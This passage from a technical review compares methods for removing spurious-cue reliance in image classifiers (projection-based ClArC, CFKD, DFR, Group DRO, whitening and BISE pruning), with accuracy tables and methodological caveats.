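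| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean of the nine | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

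CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine settings and the second highest in two more. In the ninth, asymmetric Camelyon17, it left the average unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy by about 6 points. Only P-ClArC and Group DRO raised average group accuracy in every setting, though sometimes by less than a point.

Projection worked much better on some cues than on others. It raised average group accuracy from 51.1% to 78.6% on symmetric Squares, but only from 72.7% to 74.4% on symmetric CelebA Blond, where the cue is gender. Delzer and Bender got the best results on Squares by projecting directly after the first convolutional layer. For gender, an intermediate layer worked best, and projecting in the deepest layers gave poor test accuracy. This suggests that editing only the last representation can work poorly, although a direction estimated from so few minority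 images may be inaccurate in any layer.

P-ClArC and Group DRO have nearly the same mean worst-group accuracy, but their accuracy can be distributed differently across groups. On symmetric Squares, Group DRO averages 61.3% over the four groups, and no group is below 50.3%. The two majority groups can therefore average at most 72.3%, although the uncorrected network classified them almost perfectly. P-ClArC's worst-group accuracy is lower, at 37.3%, but plots of the network's predictions show no loss of accuracy on the majority groups.

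The differences between methods in any one setting may be mostly noise. Delzer and Bender trained only one biased network per setting, but they repeated some corrections with cue labels from their clustering tool. On symmetric Squares, only about 3 of the 1,000 labels differed from the true ones, yet RR-ClArC's average group accuracy changed from 79.6% to 86.8%. In the asymmetric version, about 7 labels differed, and P-ClArC's result fell from 85.2% to 76.2%. The fact that CFKD and RR-ClArC each beat P-ClArC in eight of nine settings is therefore more informative than a lead of a few points in one setting.

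Less accurate labels usually lowered accuracy. Over the five settings in which Delzer and Bender tried the clustering labels, mean average group accuracy fell from 69.6% to 65.7% for DFR, from 71.0% to 70.2% for Group DRO, from 77.6% to 74.3% for P-ClArC and from 79.1% to 75.8% for RR-ClArC. CFKD, which does not use cue labels, averaged 85.0% in the same settings. On follicles, RR-ClArC with these labels scored 68.8%, below the 72.5% for no correction.

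### Unequal conditions

Delzer and Bender also fine-tuned the layers after the projection, so their P-ClArC results don't measure editing alone, and it is hard to say how much of the gain came from each step. Fine-tuning by itself would probably have done little, since most of the uncorrected networks already classified every training image correctly, leaving almost no errors to learn from. The projection changed the representation, which may have created new errors that made further training effective. If so, another edit that disrupted the representation equally might also have helped. A control that uses a random direction could test this.

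Delzer and Bender built DFR's balanced set from the original training images, so in eight settings it had just 32 images. Because the network already classified most or all of them correctly, retraining hardly changed the last layer. On follicles, the balanced set had 372 images, the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly, and DFR raised average group accuracy by 10.2 points. DFR's low overall ranking therefore reflects the shortage of data more than a weakness of the method. Group DRO may have been limited in the same way, because Delzer and Bender applied it to networks that had already memorised the training images instead of using it from the start.

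CFKD, in contrast, had much more information. Its teacher was a network trained on a version of the data that had equal numbers of images in every group and was not used by the other methods. Delzer and Bender used this network to stand in for a human expert. They generated four counterfactuals for each of the 1,000 training and validation images, so an expert would have to judge about 4,000 images. Adding cue labels to the original 1,000 would usually be less work.

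The teacher also made it easier to decide when to stop training. The other methods relied on average group accuracy on the validation set, which had two images per minority group. CFKD used the share of generated images on which the teacher agreed that the class had changed. This measure was not always reliable, given the result on asymmetric Camelyon17, but it didn't depend on so few minority images.

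Bender also helped develop CFKD and the counterfactual generator it uses, so this is not an independent test of CFKD. Bias in the choice of settings is unlikely to explain all of its large lead over P-ClArC, but an independent comparison that gave every method the same number of human judgements would be more convincing.

Projection has a clear computational advantage. Estimating the direction took seconds, and fine-tuning typically took one or two minutes. RR-ClArC sometimes needed more than 200 passes over the training data, and small changes to its settings could change the result drastically. Group DRO often needed several hundred passes, though it never took longer than two hours. CFKD needed the most computation because it has to generate so many images. These differences matter when researchers have to try many layers and directions, but even the slower methods are practical for datasets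 of this size.

### Core features in biased networks

DFR can work only if a biased network still encodes the core feature. The CFKD results suggest that it often does, because CFKD also retrained only the last layer in this study. On symmetric Squares, the uncorrected network misclassified nearly every image in its worst group. After CFKD retrained the last layer, average group accuracy was 94.5%, so the biased network's last representation must already have contained the brightness of the small square.

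The faces are better evidence because even an untrained network might preserve something as simple as brightness. On asymmetric CelebA Smiling, training a new last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 1.0% to 84.4%. The shortage of data explains DFR's poor results on simple features better than Delzer and Bender's suggestion that the last layer is a bad place to separate them, since CFKD retrained the same layer and did well on the same datasets.

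This is encouraging for editing, since removing a cue can't supply a core feature that the network never learned. But the feature also has to have enough influence on the answer once the cue is gone. Suppose the network computes

$$z = 3b + 0.5s + n,$$

where $b = \pm 1$ is the cue, $s = \pm 1$ is the core feature and $n$ is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise could come from features that the network used to memorise individual training images.

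| | Majority groups | Minority groups |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | almost 100% | 0.6% |
| Cue deleted, $z = 0.5s + n$ | 69% | 69% |
| Cue deleted and core feature reweighted, $z = 2s + n$ | 98% | 98% |

In this example, the edit removes the spurious cue and nothing else, but accuracy on the majority groups still falls by about 31 points. The network had relied on the cue, so it had learned to give little weight to the core feature. Retraining the last layer after the edit could recover most of that loss. A fall in accuracy after projection therefore does not always mean that the bias direction was wrong.

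### Whitening before refitting

Cue labels may not be necessary to give core features more weight. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, published in September, start from the usual penalty on large weights, $\|w\|^2$. Take the directions in which the representation varies independently, and let $\sigma_k^2$ be the variance along direction $k$. If $u_k$ is the classifier's weight on that direction after rescaling it to variance one, the penalty is

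$$\|w\|^2 = \sum_k \frac{u_k^2}{\sigma_k^2}.$$

If the background varies along a direction with variance 25 and the bird along one with variance 1, giving the background the same influence on the score as the bird incurs only 1/25 of the penalty, so the penalty favours the background. Whitening removes this advantage by making every variance equal to one. Training without a penalty often favours the background too, because when a linear classifier can fit every training image, gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights for a given margin.

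Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, whitened its last representation and fitted a new linear classifier. Averaged over ten runs, worst-group accuracy was 13.5 points higher than without whitening and 23.6 points higher than after standardisation, which scales each coordinate to variance one but leaves the coordinates correlated. Whitening also improved worst-group and average group accuracy on CelebA. Because the earlier layers were the same in all these comparisons, the gains are further evidence that the biased network had encoded the core features.

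The method needs no cue labels, even to choose the penalty strength. That strength was chosen by validation accuracy averaged over the two classes, although the Waterbirds validation set had the same spurious correlation as the training set and contained only 13 waterbirds on land.

Whitening does not erase the cue. It is a reversible linear transformation, so the background remains as readable as before. Nor does it remove the cue's correlation with the label. Holstege and colleagues analysed a synthetic dataset in which the cue and the core feature are equally noisy, apart from a difference in scale. The table applies their formula to a cue that agrees with the label 90% of the time, in a setting with more noise features than training images:

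| Noise in each feature (standard deviation) | Influence of the core feature | Influence of the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The scale of the cue does not affect these values. When both features are clear, the classifier uses almost only the core feature. When both are noisy, it also uses the cue, which provides extra evidence about the label.

The approach also assumes that the cue varies more than the core feature, which is not always true. Whitening made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a text benchmark in which negation words are the cue. Holstege and colleagues found that combining whitening with DFR improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. Whitening can also magnify directions that contain almost only noise, especially when there are about as many dimensions as images. The researchers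 reduced this risk by adjusting the estimated variances before whitening.

### Searching for an unbiased subnetwork

If a biased network already contains the core features, it may also contain a smaller network that relies mostly on them. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues searched for such subnetworks in *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) by switching off some of a network's units and leaving the weights of the others unchanged. Their method, BISE, gives each neuron or filter an adjustable number and keeps the unit on only if that number is zero or higher.

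Training adjusts these numbers to minimise

$$J = L_r + \gamma\, I(\hat b; b).$$

The first term, $L_r$, is the classification loss with extra weight on small groups. The second is an estimate of how much information about the cue $b$ an additional classifier can extract from the last representation. Here $\hat b$ is that classifier's prediction and $\gamma$ is the term's weight. The standard version therefore needs cue labels for the training images.

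The table shows accuracy on test images without the spurious correlation. The spurious cue is the background colour in BiasedMNIST and the type of image corruption, such as noise or blur, in Corrupted-CIFAR10.

| Dataset and share of training images in which the cue agrees with the label | Original | Pruned | Pruned and fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiasedMNIST, 99% | 88.9% | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| BiasedMNIST, 99.7% | 66.1% | 90.8% | 95.9% |
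| Corrupted-CIFAR10, 95% | 47.2% | 55.4% | 57.2% |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10, 98% | 33.4% | 42.8% | 50.5% |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10, 99% | 26.9% | 23.1% | 42.4% |
| Corrupted-CIFAR10, 99.5% | 22.0% | 21.9% | 34.2% |

On BiasedMNIST, removing units alone greatly improved accuracy. Switching off randomly chosen filters, or those with the smallest weights, never improved it, so the choice of units mattered. On CelebA, accuracy rose from 76.5% to about 90% after BISE removed around two thirds of the network's parameters. A version that inferred the cue labels from a briefly trained network's mistakes reached 85.1%, or 87.5% when the researchers used validation data to choose the best subnetwork. Both figures are averages of the three best runs, so they somewhat overstate typical accuracy.

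Most of the benefit came from giving small groups more weight, and almost none from hiding the cue. On BiasedMNIST at 99%, accuracy was 96.0% with the reweighted loss alone, 91.1% with the term that hides the cue but no reweighting, and 96.1% with both. BISE is therefore much like retraining in that it uses group labels to improve performance on small groups, but it can only switch units on or off.

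That restriction was a serious handicap when the correlation was very strong. On Corrupted-CIFAR10, pruning alone did not help at 99% or 99.5%, and results at 99% varied by about 11 points between runs. Fine-tuning the pruned network added 12 to 19 points in these two cases, compared with less than 2 points at 95%. The main results lack a control that fine-tunes the original network with the same reweighted loss, so one can't tell whether pruning first made the fine-tuning more effective.

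Pruning also worked poorly with two cues at once. De Moura Matos and colleagues tested BISE on digits with one background colour on the left and another on the right. When only the left colour was misleading, pruning raised accuracy from 30.3% to 44.5%. When only the right colour was misleading, pruning lowered accuracy from 97.2% to 88.8%, which suggests that the pruned network relied more on the right colour than the original had. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 71.1% and 97.5%. When both colours were misleading, accuracy was 5.2% before pruning, 7.7% after it and 13.7% after fine-tuning.
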